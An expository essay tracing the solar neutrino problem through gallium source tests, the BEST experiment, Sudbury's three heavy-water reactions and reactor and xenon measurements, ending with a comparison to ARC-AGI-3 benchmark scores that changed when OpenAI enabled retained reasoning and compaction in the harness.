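It is hard to model a Sun without beryllium-7 neutrinos, because the Sun makes its boron-8 from beryllium-7. A cooler core would not solve this, since cooling reduces the boron-8 neutrinos more than the beryllium-7 ones. In *Do Solar Neutrino Experiments Imply New Physics?*, Bahcall and Bethe (1992) assumed that the boron-8 flux scales roughly as the 18th power of the central temperature (later estimates put it nearer the 25th) and the beryllium-7 flux as the 8th. On those figures, a core cool enough to halve the boron-8 neutrinos still emits almost three quarters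 of the beryllium-7 ones.

They also took 1,000 solar models, each with its reaction rates, composition, age and opacity drawn at random from the ranges that measurements allowed. None predicted less than 5.8 SNU for chlorine. They then replaced the boron-8 flux in every model with a value drawn from Kamiokande's measurement, as if that part of solar theory were wrong. The typical prediction fell from 8 to 4.7 SNU, but none of the models came within three standard errors of the Homestake result.

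Some physicists still looked for the explanation in the Sun. Dar, in *Standard Physics Solution To The Solar Neutrino Problem?*, argued that Kamiokande's flux agreed with a standard solar model within the uncertainties, and that processes missing from the model might suppress beryllium-7. One candidate was a dense-plasma effect that would make beryllium-7 capture protons far more readily. Bahcall had already calculated that the capture rate would have to rise more than a hundredfold to change the beryllium-7 neutrino flux much. Such a rise would also produce vastly more boron-8, unless something else limited it.

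The alternative was experimental error. Bahcall concluded that if the solar model was right about beryllium-7 and neutrinos did not change, at least three of the four experiments then running had to be wrong: both gallium experiments, and either Homestake or Kamiokande.

This was a strong case that something happened to the neutrinos on their way to the detectors, but it did not establish what. By 1998 three versions of oscillation fitted the data, one with very slight mixing between flavours and two with strong mixing. No one had yet detected the flavours that the electron neutrinos were supposed to have turned into. The water detector was slightly sensitive to them, but it covered a different range of energies from the chlorine and gallium detectors, so no one could solve the readings for E and X without a solar model.

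The contradiction disappears if other flavours contribute to Super-Kamiokande's count. Suppose the Sun emits the predicted 5.15 million boron-8 neutrinos, and that Super-Kamiokande's 2.44 million is E + X/6. Then E is about 1.9 million, which accounts for 2.1 SNU in chlorine rather than 2.7 and leaves roughly 0.45 SNU for beryllium-7 and the others. The "missing" beryllium-7 neutrinos would be partly an artefact of counting other flavours as electron neutrinos. But this calculation takes its total from the solar model, which Dar and others doubted. A detector equally sensitive to all flavours would measure the total directly, but none was running in 1998.

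### Gallium and a source of known strength

The gallium teams tested their detectors with neutrinos from an artificial source, which Davis had never managed to do. They used chromium-51, which emits neutrinos mostly at 0.75 MeV, and later argon-37, the isotope that Davis counted at Homestake. Both decay by capturing one of their own electrons and emitting a neutrino. The teams could measure a source's strength in several ways, including by the heat it gave off, so they knew how many neutrinos entered the gallium.

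At first the tests looked reassuring. *Measurement of the response of a gallium metal solar neutrino experiment* (Abdurashitov, Gavrin and colleagues, 1998) reports that a 517,000-curie chromium source placed inside 13 tonnes of gallium produced 0.95 ± 0.12 of the expected germanium. GALLEX's two chromium tests gave a combined ratio of 0.92 ± 0.08. Both teams took this as evidence that their solar results were reliable. That was reasonable, because they were trying to exclude an error of 40 or 50 per cent.

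In 2004 SAGE's argon source gave a lower ratio, about 0.8, and a reanalysis lowered GALLEX's second result to a similar level. Abdurashitov, Gavrin and colleagues (2009), in *Measurement of the solar neutrino capture rate with gallium metal. III*, put the average of all four tests at 0.87 ± 0.05. They considered faulty efficiencies very unlikely because both teams had repeatedly checked the chemistry and the counters. Chance would produce a disagreement this large about 5 per cent of the time. They favoured the explanation that theorists had overestimated how often a capture leaves germanium in one of its two lowest excited states. Excluding those captures from the prediction raised the ratio to 0.92 ± 0.06, which is compatible with 1.

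None of this reconciled the measurements with the standard prediction for the Sun. Dividing SAGE's 67.2 SNU by 0.87 gives 77 SNU, still far below the predicted 129. However, the Particle Data Group's *νe Capture Rates from Radiochemical Experiments* warns that the gallium results may need a further 15 per cent uncertainty.

A known source fixes N in R = s × f × N but does not separate s from f, so a low reading may mean that gallium captures fewer neutrinos than theorists calculate or that some neutrinos vanish before they reach it. Oscillation among the known flavours could not explain such a loss, because at 0.75 MeV the oscillation that affects solar neutrinos takes about 25 kilometres to complete a cycle, and these neutrinos travelled only about a metre. Some physicists instead proposed a fourth, "sterile" neutrino, which none of these detectors could detect because it would not interact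 through the weak force.

### The BEST experiment

The Baksan Experiment on Sterile Transitions (BEST) was designed to distinguish these possibilities. In July 2019 the team lowered a chromium source of 3.4 million curies into the centre of a sphere holding 7.5 tonnes of liquid gallium, which sat inside a cylinder holding another 40 tonnes. Neutrinos crossed nearly the same thickness of gallium in each zone, so the two zones should have produced germanium at similar rates. An error in the capture cross-section would lower both rates by the same proportion. Oscillation into a sterile neutrino might lower one rate more than the other, because the outer zone was farther from the source.

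The team exposed the gallium ten times, for about nine days each, and extracted the germanium from the two zones separately. Barinov, Cleveland and colleagues (2021), in *Results from the Baksan Experiment on Sterile Transitions (BEST)*, reported:

| Zone | Measured (atoms a day) | Expected (atoms a day) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 54.9 | 69.4 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |
| Outer | 55.6 | 72.6 | 0.77 ± 0.05 |

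The counted atoms decayed with a half-life of about 11 days, as germanium-71 should, and production fell at the rate of chromium-51 decay. The deficit was larger than the earlier average and much harder to attribute to chance. The comparison between zones did not identify the cause. A wrong cross-section would produce equal deficits, but so would a sterile oscillation with a cycle much shorter than the zones, because its effect would average out.

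### The anomaly in 2025 and 2026

Sterile neutrinos have since become a less likely explanation for the gallium deficit. To produce it, the fourth state would need to mix with the others at about 10 per cent, whereas *Testing the three massive neutrino paradigm* (2026) cites limits of 2.5 to 4.5 per cent from other data. Reactor experiments and the KATRIN measurement of the neutrino's mass also disfavour the mixing this would require.

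The explanation that SAGE's physicists preferred in 2009 has not resolved the discrepancy either. Physicists calculate most of the cross-section from the half-life of germanium-71, whose decay is the capture reaction in reverse. The half-life determines the cross-section for capture to germanium-71's lowest state, and with BEST's results included, a deficit remains even if the excited states contribute nothing. *Reassessing the gallium anomaly using self-consistent electron wave functions* (2025) recalculated the cross-section and put the discrepancy at 4.7 or 5.5 standard deviations, depending on which data it used for the excited states.

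Cadeddu, Cargioli and colleagues (2025), in *Possible solution to the gallium anomaly moving beyond the leptonic wave function*, questioned the step from the half-life to the cross-section. The usual calculation treats the electron's wave function as constant across the nucleus, so the nuclear part is the same in both directions. They dropped that assumption and used adjustable curves to describe how the transition is spread through the nucleus. Some of the curves reproduced both the half-life and the low capture rates, but they had been fitted to those numbers rather than derived from nuclear theory.

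Castillo, Frycz and Menéndez supplied the missing calculation in *Possible Solution to the Gallium Anomaly?* (November 2026). They calculated the distribution in nine ways with a standard model of the nucleus, and each time the predicted capture rate stayed about 20 per cent above the measured one. The fitted curves that remove the anomaly are 100 to 1,000 times larger than the calculated ones, and the positive and negative parts of the fitted curves have to cancel almost exactly.

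A month earlier, Elliott and Robertson had tested gallium with neutrinos from the Sun. Other detectors have measured most of the Sun's neutrino fluxes through reactions that do not involve gallium, and the Sun's brightness fixes the pp flux. Allowing for flavour change, Elliott and Robertson calculated that gallium should register 67.5 SNU. The measured rate is 66.1 ± 3.1 SNU, or 98 per cent of that. They concluded that neither the cross-section nor the efficiencies can be the cause. The test is good at detecting an error that affects all energies alike, because such an error would have lowered the expected rate to about 55 SNU. It is less sensitive to an error confined to energies near those of chromium neutrinos, because 40 of the 67.5 SNU come from pp neutrinos, which have less energy.

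The deficit has persisted for about thirty years in tests with sources whose strength the experimenters measured themselves, and more data have made it more significant. Several groups now want to detect the neutrinos with a different reaction. Chauhan and Huber (2025), in *LIQUIDating the Gallium Anomaly*, propose an indium target, whose response physicists could calibrate with the Sun's beryllium-7 neutrinos. *Testing the Gallium anomaly using Electron-Neutrino Scattering* (2025) proposes counting a source's neutrinos by the electrons they scatter, as Kamiokande did. A normal count would suggest that the problem lies with gallium, while a low count would suggest a problem with the source or that neutrinos disappear.

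## The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory and its three reactions

By 1998 physicists had low readings from five detectors and good reason to think that something happened to neutrinos on the way to Earth. But *Neutrino Oscillations and the Solar Neutrino Problem*, a review from shortly before Sudbury's first results, calls the case for oscillation "in a sense, circumstantial", because it combined several experiments, none of which required new physics on its own. Every estimate of the missing flavours also relied on the solar model for the total number of neutrinos, until the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory measured that total directly.

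### Chen's proposal

Herbert Chen, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, worked out how to do this while Homestake was still the only solar neutrino experiment with results. *Direct Approach to Resolve the Solar-Neutrino Problem* (Chen, 1985) proposed observing boron-8 neutrinos through two reactions, one that only electron neutrinos can cause and one that every flavour can cause. The two rates would give the electron neutrino flux and the total flux separately. Comparing the two fluxes would test whether neutrinos oscillate, and the total could also be used to test the solar model.

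Chen's detector needed a large amount of heavy water, which is extremely expensive. Canada kept a stock for its nuclear reactors, and McDonald recounts that Chen asked Cliff Hargrove, a former colleague in Canada, whether the country might lend some. Sixteen Canadian and American scientists formed a collaboration in 1984, led by Chen and George Ewan. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited lent them 1,000 tonnes, and they built the detector two kilometres underground in a working nickel mine near Sudbury, Ontario. Chen died of leukaemia in 1987, years before the detector recorded any data.

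### Why heavy water allows three reactions

Heavy water contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. The nucleus of deuterium, called a deuteron, is one proton and one neutron held together so loosely that 2.2 MeV is enough to separate them. A boron-8 neutrino can break up a deuteron in two ways, and it can also scatter an electron, as in Kamiokande:

Charged current: electron neutrino + deuteron → proton + proton + electron

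Neutral current: any neutrino + deuteron → proton + neutron + neutrino

Elastic scattering: any neutrino + electron → neutrino + electron

The charged-current reaction is Davis's reaction with a different nucleus, and for the same reason only electron neutrinos from the Sun can cause it. In the neutral-current reaction, the neutrino breaks the deuteron apart and keeps its flavour, so it doesn't have to make a heavier particle, and all three flavours do this equally often. Neutrinos of any flavour can also hit a chlorine nucleus without changing it into another element, but Davis could not have found that nucleus among 10^30 others. A deuteron that breaks apart releases a neutron, which physicists can detect.

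Elastic scattering is more sensitive to muon and tau neutrinos than the charged-current reaction, but less sensitive than the neutral-current one. Electron neutrinos can scatter an electron through both the charged and the neutral current, whereas muon and tau neutrinos can use only the neutral current. Aharmim, Ahmad and colleagues put the electron neutrino's cross-section at about 6.5 times that of the others in *Measurement of the νe and Total 8B Solar Neutrino Fluxes*. The coefficient for the other flavours is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is slightly more exact than the one sixth used for Kamiokande.

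### Sorting the flashes

The heavy water filled a transparent acrylic sphere 12 metres across. On a steel frame around the sphere, 9,456 light sensors detected Cherenkov light, and about 7,000 tonnes of ordinary water shielded the heavy water from radiation from the rock. Electrons from the charged-current and elastic-scattering reactions gave off Cherenkov light directly. A neutron gives off no Cherenkov light because it has no charge. Neutrons slowed down in the heavy water, and some were captured by another deuteron, which emitted a gamma ray of 6.25 MeV. The gamma ray then knocked an electron loose, and that electron gave off Cherenkov light.

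All three reactions therefore ended in a similar flash, and the experimenters could not tell which reaction had caused any particular one. They could estimate how many came from each, because the reactions differed in the energy, direction and position of their flashes:

| Reaction | Energy | Direction | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged current | Follows the neutrino's energy | Slightly more often back towards the Sun | Evenly spread through the heavy water |
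| Elastic scattering | Mostly low | Away from the Sun | Evenly spread, and in the ordinary water too |
| Neutral current | Around 6 MeV or below | No preference | Fewer near the edge, where neutrons escape |

Ahmad, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*, analysed 306.4 days of data from November 1999 to May 2001. Cuts on energy and position left 2,928 events. They simulated the pattern each reaction should make and looked for the mixture that best matched the data. The best fit had 1,968 charged-current events, 264 elastic-scattering events and 577 neutral-current events. Background accounted for the remaining 120 or so.

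To convert 577 captures into a number of neutrinos, the team had to know how many neutrons they had missed. They lowered a californium-252 source, which emits neutrons as its nuclei split, into the heavy water. From these tests they calculated that deuterons would capture 29.9 ± 1.1 per cent of neutrons released evenly through the tank. Only 14.4 per cent of those released would be captured and also pass the cuts on energy and position. The 577 events therefore represent about 4,000 neutrons, or 13 a day in 1,000 tonnes of heavy water.

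Radioactivity could also free neutrons. Any gamma ray above 2.2 MeV can split a deuteron, and the neutron it releases is the same as one released by a neutrino. Traces of uranium and thorium produce such gamma rays, so the team aimed to keep thorium below four parts in 10¹⁵. They measured the contamination by extracting decay products from hundreds of tonnes of water at a time, and separately by counting the faint flashes that the decays made below the energy cut. The two methods agreed. In total, the team expected 78 ± 12 background neutrons among the events, and even twice that number would have been far too few to account for the signal.

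### The comparison of 2001

The neutral-current result took longest, so the collaboration published results from the other two reactions first, in June 2001. In *Measurement of the rate of νe+d→p+p+e− interactions produced by 8B solar neutrinos*, Ahmad, Allen and colleagues set a higher energy cut, which removed most of the neutron captures. They developed the analysis on about 70 per cent of the data and settled every step before looking at the rest, so they could not adjust the method to suit the answer.

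The charged-current flux was 1.75 ± 0.15 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, or 35 per cent of the solar model's prediction. On its own, this was one more measurement of electron neutrinos at about a third of the predicted flux.

The comparison with elastic scattering was more informative. Physicists calculated the elastic-scattering flux as if every neutrino were an electron neutrino, so it should have matched the charged-current flux of 1.75 if the Sun's neutrinos had not changed flavour. Sudbury's own elastic-scattering flux was 2.39, but its error of almost 0.4 was too large to show a clear difference. Super-Kamiokande's far larger sample gave 2.32 ± 0.09, which exceeded the charged-current flux by 0.57 ± 0.17, or 3.3 standard deviations.

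If that excess came from muon and tau neutrinos, which scatter electrons 0.154 times as often as electron neutrinos do, there had to be 0.57/0.154 = 3.7 million of them. Adding the electron neutrinos gave a total of 5.44 ± 0.99 million, in line with solar models. But elastic scattering responds too weakly to muon and tau neutrinos to count them well. Dividing by 0.154 also multiplies the error by 6.5, which left the total uncertain by almost a fifth.

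### Three equations and two unknowns

The neutral-current result followed in 2002. With E for the electron neutrinos and X for the other flavours, in millions per square centimetre per second, the readings were:

Charged current: E = 1.76 ± 0.11

Neutral current: E + X = 5.09 ± 0.64

Elastic scattering: E + 0.154X = 2.39 ± 0.27

Subtracting the charged-current reading from the neutral-current one gives X = 3.33. These values predict an elastic-scattering reading of 1.76 + 0.154 × 3.33 = 2.27. SNO measured 2.39, which matches the prediction well within the measurement's error. Super-Kamiokande, a separate detector, used elastic scattering without counting neutrons and measured 2.32, even closer to the value predicted from the two heavy-water reactions.

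Fitting all three readings together raised X slightly, to 3.41 with an error of about 0.65, because the elastic-scattering reading was a little high. That is 5.3 standard deviations above zero, the value X would have if no neutrino had changed flavour. Adding Super-Kamiokande's measurement raised the difference to 5.5 standard deviations.

The total also matched the solar model, which predicted 5.05 million boron-8 neutrinos, while the neutral current reaction gave 5.09 million. The closeness of the match was partly luck, since the measurement was uncertain by about 12 per cent and the prediction by up to 20 per cent. Even so, the result ruled out a Sun that made only a third of the predicted boron-8 neutrinos, and it confirmed Bahcall's calculation of them.

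To sort the events by energy, the team had assumed that the electron neutrinos arrived with the normal boron-8 spread of energies. If flavour change affected some energies more than others, the fit might have counted charged-current events as neutron captures. When the team dropped this assumption and used only direction and position, the new total was 6.4 ± 1.7, which agreed with the earlier one but was much less precise.

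The team improved on this by dissolving two tonnes of salt in the heavy water. Chlorine captures neutrons far more readily than deuterium does, and *Direct observation of neutrino oscillations at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* puts the share captured at about 25 per cent before the salt was added and 85 per cent after. A capture on chlorine also releases more energy, usually as several gamma rays, so its light spreads more evenly over the sensors than the cone of light from a single electron. The team could now identify neutrons by the pattern of light, without assuming how the energies were distributed. *Electron Energy Spectra, Fluxes, and Day-Night Asymmetries of 8B Solar Neutrinos* reports a total of 4.94 ± 0.4, against 1.68 from the charged current and 2.35 from elastic scattering.

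For a third phase, the team installed counters filled with helium-3. These detected neutrons independently of the light sensors, as *Results from the Neutral Current Detector phase of the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* (2009) explains. The collaboration's final analysis of all three phases gave a total of 5.25 ± 0.20 million. The total had changed little as the team counted neutrons with deuterium, then chlorine, then helium-3.

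### How the Sun's matter changes the flavours

In the 2002 data, 35 per cent of the neutrinos (1.76/5.09) arrived as electron neutrinos. Two-flavour oscillation in empty space cannot reduce the fraction below one half, but the matter effect that Mikheyev, Smirnov and Wolfenstein had described can produce a fraction this low.

An electron neutrino in empty space is a mixture of two mass states, 69 per cent the lighter and 31 per cent the heavier, for a mixing angle of about 34 degrees. The dense electrons in the Sun's core give it extra energy, so much that a typical boron-8 neutrino that Sudbury could detect starts out almost entirely in the heavier state.

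The density then falls gradually as the neutrino moves outwards. The neutrino stays in the heavier state, but the mix of flavours in that state changes. By the time the neutrino leaves the Sun, the state has the same mix as in empty space, which is only 31 per cent electron flavour. These neutrinos oscillate little on the way to Earth, because oscillation requires two states to drift out of phase and nearly all of them are in one state. About 31 per cent should register as electron neutrinos, close to the 35 per cent that Sudbury measured.

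The effect weakens at lower energies. It is small for pp and beryllium-7 neutrinos, so the formula for empty space roughly applies: 1 − ½ sin²(2 × 34°) = 0.57. This explains why the gallium detectors, which mostly detected low-energy neutrinos, had recorded more than half the predicted rate while the chlorine detector recorded a third, and why no adjustment to models of the Sun had fitted both. *Solar Neutrino Observations at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* combined the chlorine, gallium, Super-Kamiokande and Sudbury data in one fit, which strongly favoured a large mixing angle over the very slight mixing that had still been possible in 1998.

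Physicists also looked for the matter effect in the Earth, which solar neutrinos cross to reach the detector at night. In Sudbury's first phase they measured 7.0 ± 5.1 per cent more electron neutrinos at night than by day, and the salt phase result was consistent with no difference. Neither measurement was precise enough to show the effect, but the lack of a large difference helped narrow down the mixing.

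These fractions make it possible to calculate what Homestake should have recorded. The predicted rates below come from the version of the standard solar model that gives 7.6 SNU in total:

| Neutrinos | Predicted without flavour change (SNU) | Fraction still electron neutrinos | Expected (SNU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron-8 | 5.76 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Beryllium-7 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| pep | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.1 |
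| From reactions involving carbon, nitrogen and oxygen | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| Total | 7.6 | | 3.0 |

Davis's team measured 2.56 ± 0.23 SNU. Flavour change therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the deficit, and the remaining gap of 0.5 SNU is less than two standard errors once the estimate's uncertainty is included. Multiplying the whole 7.6 SNU by 0.35 would wrongly apply the boron-8 fraction to low-energy neutrinos, which change flavour less, even though the result, 2.7 SNU, is closer to the measurement.

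### Tests with nuclear reactors

KamLAND, a detector in the same Japanese mine as Super-Kamiokande, tested the explanation without using the Sun. It held 1,000 tonnes of liquid scintillator, a fluid that gives off light when charged particles pass through it, and recorded electron antineutrinos from nuclear power stations. Physics Today's *Direct Measurement of the Sun’s Total Neutrino Output Confirms Flavor Metamorphosis* (2002), written as KamLAND was starting up, describes these reactors, 80 to 800 kilometres away, as well placed for the test. With the mass difference the solar data favoured, a 4 MeV antineutrino should complete an oscillation cycle in roughly 130 kilometres, so detectors about a kilometre from a reactor would have seen almost none of this effect.

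The KamLAND team could calculate the expected number of antineutrinos from the reactors' power and fuel. In December 2002 they reported 54 events, compared with about 87 expected without oscillation. Later data showed the surviving fraction rising and falling with energy, as the oscillation formula predicts. According to *Precision measurements of 2-3 oscillation parameters in the next-generation long-baseline experiments* (2026), the combined analysis of KamLAND and Sudbury data gave a mass difference, Δm², of 7.59 × 10^-5 squared electronvolts and a tan²θ of 0.47, or an angle of about 34 degrees.

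In Shapere's terms, KamLAND had a different source and receiver from the Sudbury experiment, and only the physics of the path was the same. Its deficit so could not have been caused by an error in the solar model or a fault in the heavy-water detector. The comparison assumes that antineutrinos oscillate the same way as neutrinos, which the standard theory requires.

The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO) in southern China now makes this test far more precisely. Its 20,000 tonnes of scintillator are about 52.5 kilometres from eight reactor cores, where an antineutrino of about 3 MeV is halfway through its cycle and most likely to have changed flavour. *First measurement of reactor neutrino oscillations at JUNO* (2025) used only 59.1 days of data and reported the mixing and mass difference 1.6 times more precisely than all earlier measurements combined. In *Measurement of Neutrino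 Oscillation Parameters at JUNO*, Adam, Ahola and colleagues (2026) extended this to 207.2 days and 8,294 candidate events. They found sin²θ = 0.3036 ± 0.0064 and Δm² = (7.388 ± 0.078) × 10^-5 squared electronvolts.

Their result corresponds to an angle of 33.4 degrees. The fit published with Sudbury's salt data gave 33.9 degrees, with an error of a little over 2 degrees. For energetic neutrinos from the Sun, sin²θ is also approximately the fraction expected to arrive as electron neutrinos. The reactor measurement in Guangdong therefore implies a fraction of about 30 per cent for boron-8 neutrinos, about one standard error below the 35 per cent that Sudbury measured in 2002.

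### Solar neutrinos in liquid xenon

For many years, Sudbury's neutral-current reaction was the only one that had counted solar neutrinos of every flavour equally. Detectors built to search for dark matter have now added another, coherent scattering, in which a neutrino bounces off a whole xenon nucleus. This is also a neutral-current process, so all three flavours contribute equally. The nucleus's recoil is tiny, and detectors have only recently become sensitive enough to detect it.

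The first sign came from PandaX-4T in China. *First Indication of Solar 8B Neutrino Flux through Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (2024) reports a boron-8 flux of 8.4 ± 3.1 million at 2.64 standard deviations. The XENONnT experiment in Italy has since reached 3.3 standard deviations. *Probing the Solar 8B Neutrino Fog with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 17 of 62 events to boron-8 neutrinos and infers a flux of 5 million (+3/−2 million). Both fluxes agree with Sudbury's total, but their errors are more than ten times larger.

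The strongest signal so far is from LUX-ZEPLIN, where Akerib et al. (2025) observed boron-8 neutrinos with a significance of 4.5 standard deviations, at a rate consistent with expectation. The experiment is in the old Homestake mine. *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026) places its predecessor at the Davis Campus on the 4,850-foot level, the same depth at which Davis counted argon atoms.

XENONnT has also detected solar neutrinos through their scattering of electrons. *First Measurement of Solar Neutrinos through Elastic Neutrino-Electron Scattering* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2026) reported a pp flux of 102 ± 20 billion per square centimetre per second, with a signal 5.0 standard deviations above background. The Sun's brightness implies only about 64 billion neutrinos of all kinds, but the error is large enough that chance could explain the difference. XENONnT has now detected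 solar neutrinos through two reactions with different sensitivities to flavour. The results cannot be combined to find E and X as Sudbury's were, because the electrons mainly reveal pp neutrinos below 0.42 MeV, while the recoiling nuclei reveal boron-8 neutrinos of around 9 to 14 MeV.

### What made the second channel decisive

Sudbury settled the cause of the deficit because its measurements met five conditions:

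1. Physicists knew how sensitive each channel was. They could calculate the cross-sections from standard particle theory to within about 2 per cent, and the californium source fixed the efficiency for neutrons to within about 4 per cent. To explain the gap between 1.76 and 5.09 by a mistaken sensitivity, one of them would have had to be wrong by almost a factor of three.

2. The total was the same for every channel. The reactions took place in the same tank during the same months, and the choice of reaction had no effect on how many neutrinos the Sun emitted. The channels did cover somewhat different ranges of energy, which is why the assumption about the boron-8 energies needed checking.

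3. One channel was equally sensitive to all three flavours. The neutral current gave the total without anyone having to know how many neutrinos had changed, or whether they had become muon or tau neutrinos. It would still have missed sterile neutrinos, as every other channel would.

4. There were more equations than unknowns. Two readings would have given some value for E and X even if one of them had been wrong. A third reading could have contradicted the other two, and it agreed.

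5. There was an independent prediction of the total. Bahcall and his colleagues had calculated 5.05 million from the physics of the Sun, without using any of Sudbury's data. Their figure also limits what all three channels could have missed, because if a large share of the neutrinos had become sterile, the measured total would probably have fallen well short of the prediction. The errors in 2002 still left room for a loss of about a fifth.

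## ARC-AGI-3: one model measured through two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest equivalent in AI testing to Sudbury's comparison of reactions. It is a set of puzzle games that testers have given to the same models through two harnesses. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent through one harness and 99.9 per cent through the other, with no retraining in between.

### Games without instructions

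The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) is a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in 2024. It builds tests to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games it made for this purpose.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", so a player can't rely on cultural knowledge. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. A language model receives the grid as text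 and replies with its next action.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the Semi-Private set, for the official scores of commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted only games that at least two of them finished at the first attempt. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games because every game met this standard, although a typical person does not score 100 per cent.

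### A squared score

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the model earns 1 per cent for that level instead of the 10 per cent it would earn without squaring.

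ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error, but squaring also magnifies the gaps between models. A model that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25 per cent. One that takes four times as many is half as efficient as the first but earns only a quarter of its score, about 6 per cent.

Two other rules widen the gaps. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels the last counts for a third of the score and the first for a fifteenth. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. In an official run, it would stop the model in the example after 50 actions, and the model would earn nothing for that level or any later one. A model that completes the first level but gets stuck on the second earns at most 7 per cent in such a game.

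Unlike a neutrino detector's reading, an ARC-AGI-3 score is not proportional to what it measures, so a score three times as high does not mean three times the ability.

### Launch scores and the minimal harness

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from the AI company Anthropic, scored 0.50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10 per cent.

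These models played through a deliberately simple harness, which gave them a prompt of a few sentences and no tools. ARC Prize wanted to see how a model handles a task that nobody has prepared it for, like a member of the public arriving at the testing centre. If a harness contained advice about the games, the score would partly measure the intelligence of whoever wrote the advice. Using one prompt for every model also made the scores easier to compare.

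ARC Prize had some evidence that purpose-built systems could distort the results. A small neural network trained to predict which actions would change the picture won a preview competition in 2025. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games, largely by searching until it came across a solution. None of the much more capable language models tested at launch reached 1 per cent, although they faced a different and larger set of games.

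### Two diagnoses of the low scores

In the spring of 2026 ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18 per cent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the scores to the models' reasoning. Most often, a model noticed an action's effect, such as a key rotating an object, but did not work out what it meant for the game as a whole. GPT-5.5 recognised that one game involved mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus 4.7 tended to stick to a wrong theory.

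In July OpenAI came to a different conclusion about its own models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to the harness. The model scored only 7.8 per cent, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. As at Homestake, the result was far below what other evidence had led people to expect.

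Sol writes private reasoning before each reply, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 complete grids.

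OpenAI changed both settings. With retained reasoning, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation from one turn to the next. With compaction, it summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

Together the two changes raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so a larger token budget can't explain the improvement. Sol now completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

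The threefold rise is less dramatic than it looks because of the squaring. Sol could have tripled its score on the same levels with only about 40 per cent fewer actions, and it also completed more levels. It is more useful to compare Sol with the average human tester, who scored 48 per cent by OpenAI's estimate from ARC Prize's own recordings. Sol's score rose from just over a quarter of that figure to about four fifths.

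OpenAI's explanation also fits what ARC Prize had seen in GPT-5.5, since a model that forgets its reasoning after every move might well have the right idea and then drift away from it. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well. Forgetting doesn't obviously make a model cling to a wrong theory, though a mistaken note carried from turn to turn could. No one could tell from the recordings alone whether a model reasoned poorly or kept losing its reasoning. OpenAI could test this because it changed the harness and kept the model the same.

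### The 7.8 per cent and the 38.3 per cent

With the two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose about threefold, from 13.33 to 38.3 per cent. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists the official 13.33 per cent alongside Sol's official score on the Semi-Private games, 7.78 per cent. The rise looks fivefold if 38.3 per cent is compared with the Semi-Private score, but part of that difference comes from the change of games.

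The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The Opus 5 score was an official result, and ARC Prize does not use public games for official results. If the new settings had also multiplied Sol's Semi-Private score by 2.9, that score would have been about 22 per cent, still below Opus 5's, but the same factor might not apply.

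ARC Prize has also contradicted itself about how the sets differ. It calls the public games easier in its paper, but in its *Official Testing Policy* it calls them harder than the Semi-Private games and expects models to score lower on them. Sol's two official scores are consistent with the paper's description.

### Which settings are fair?

ARC Prize first replied that its official scores use a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. Chollet then gave a more precise criterion, The Decoder reports. He ruled out any harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every customer. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions.

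Chollet conceded that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he was willing to accept it if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. A common harness may not have guaranteed parity either. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

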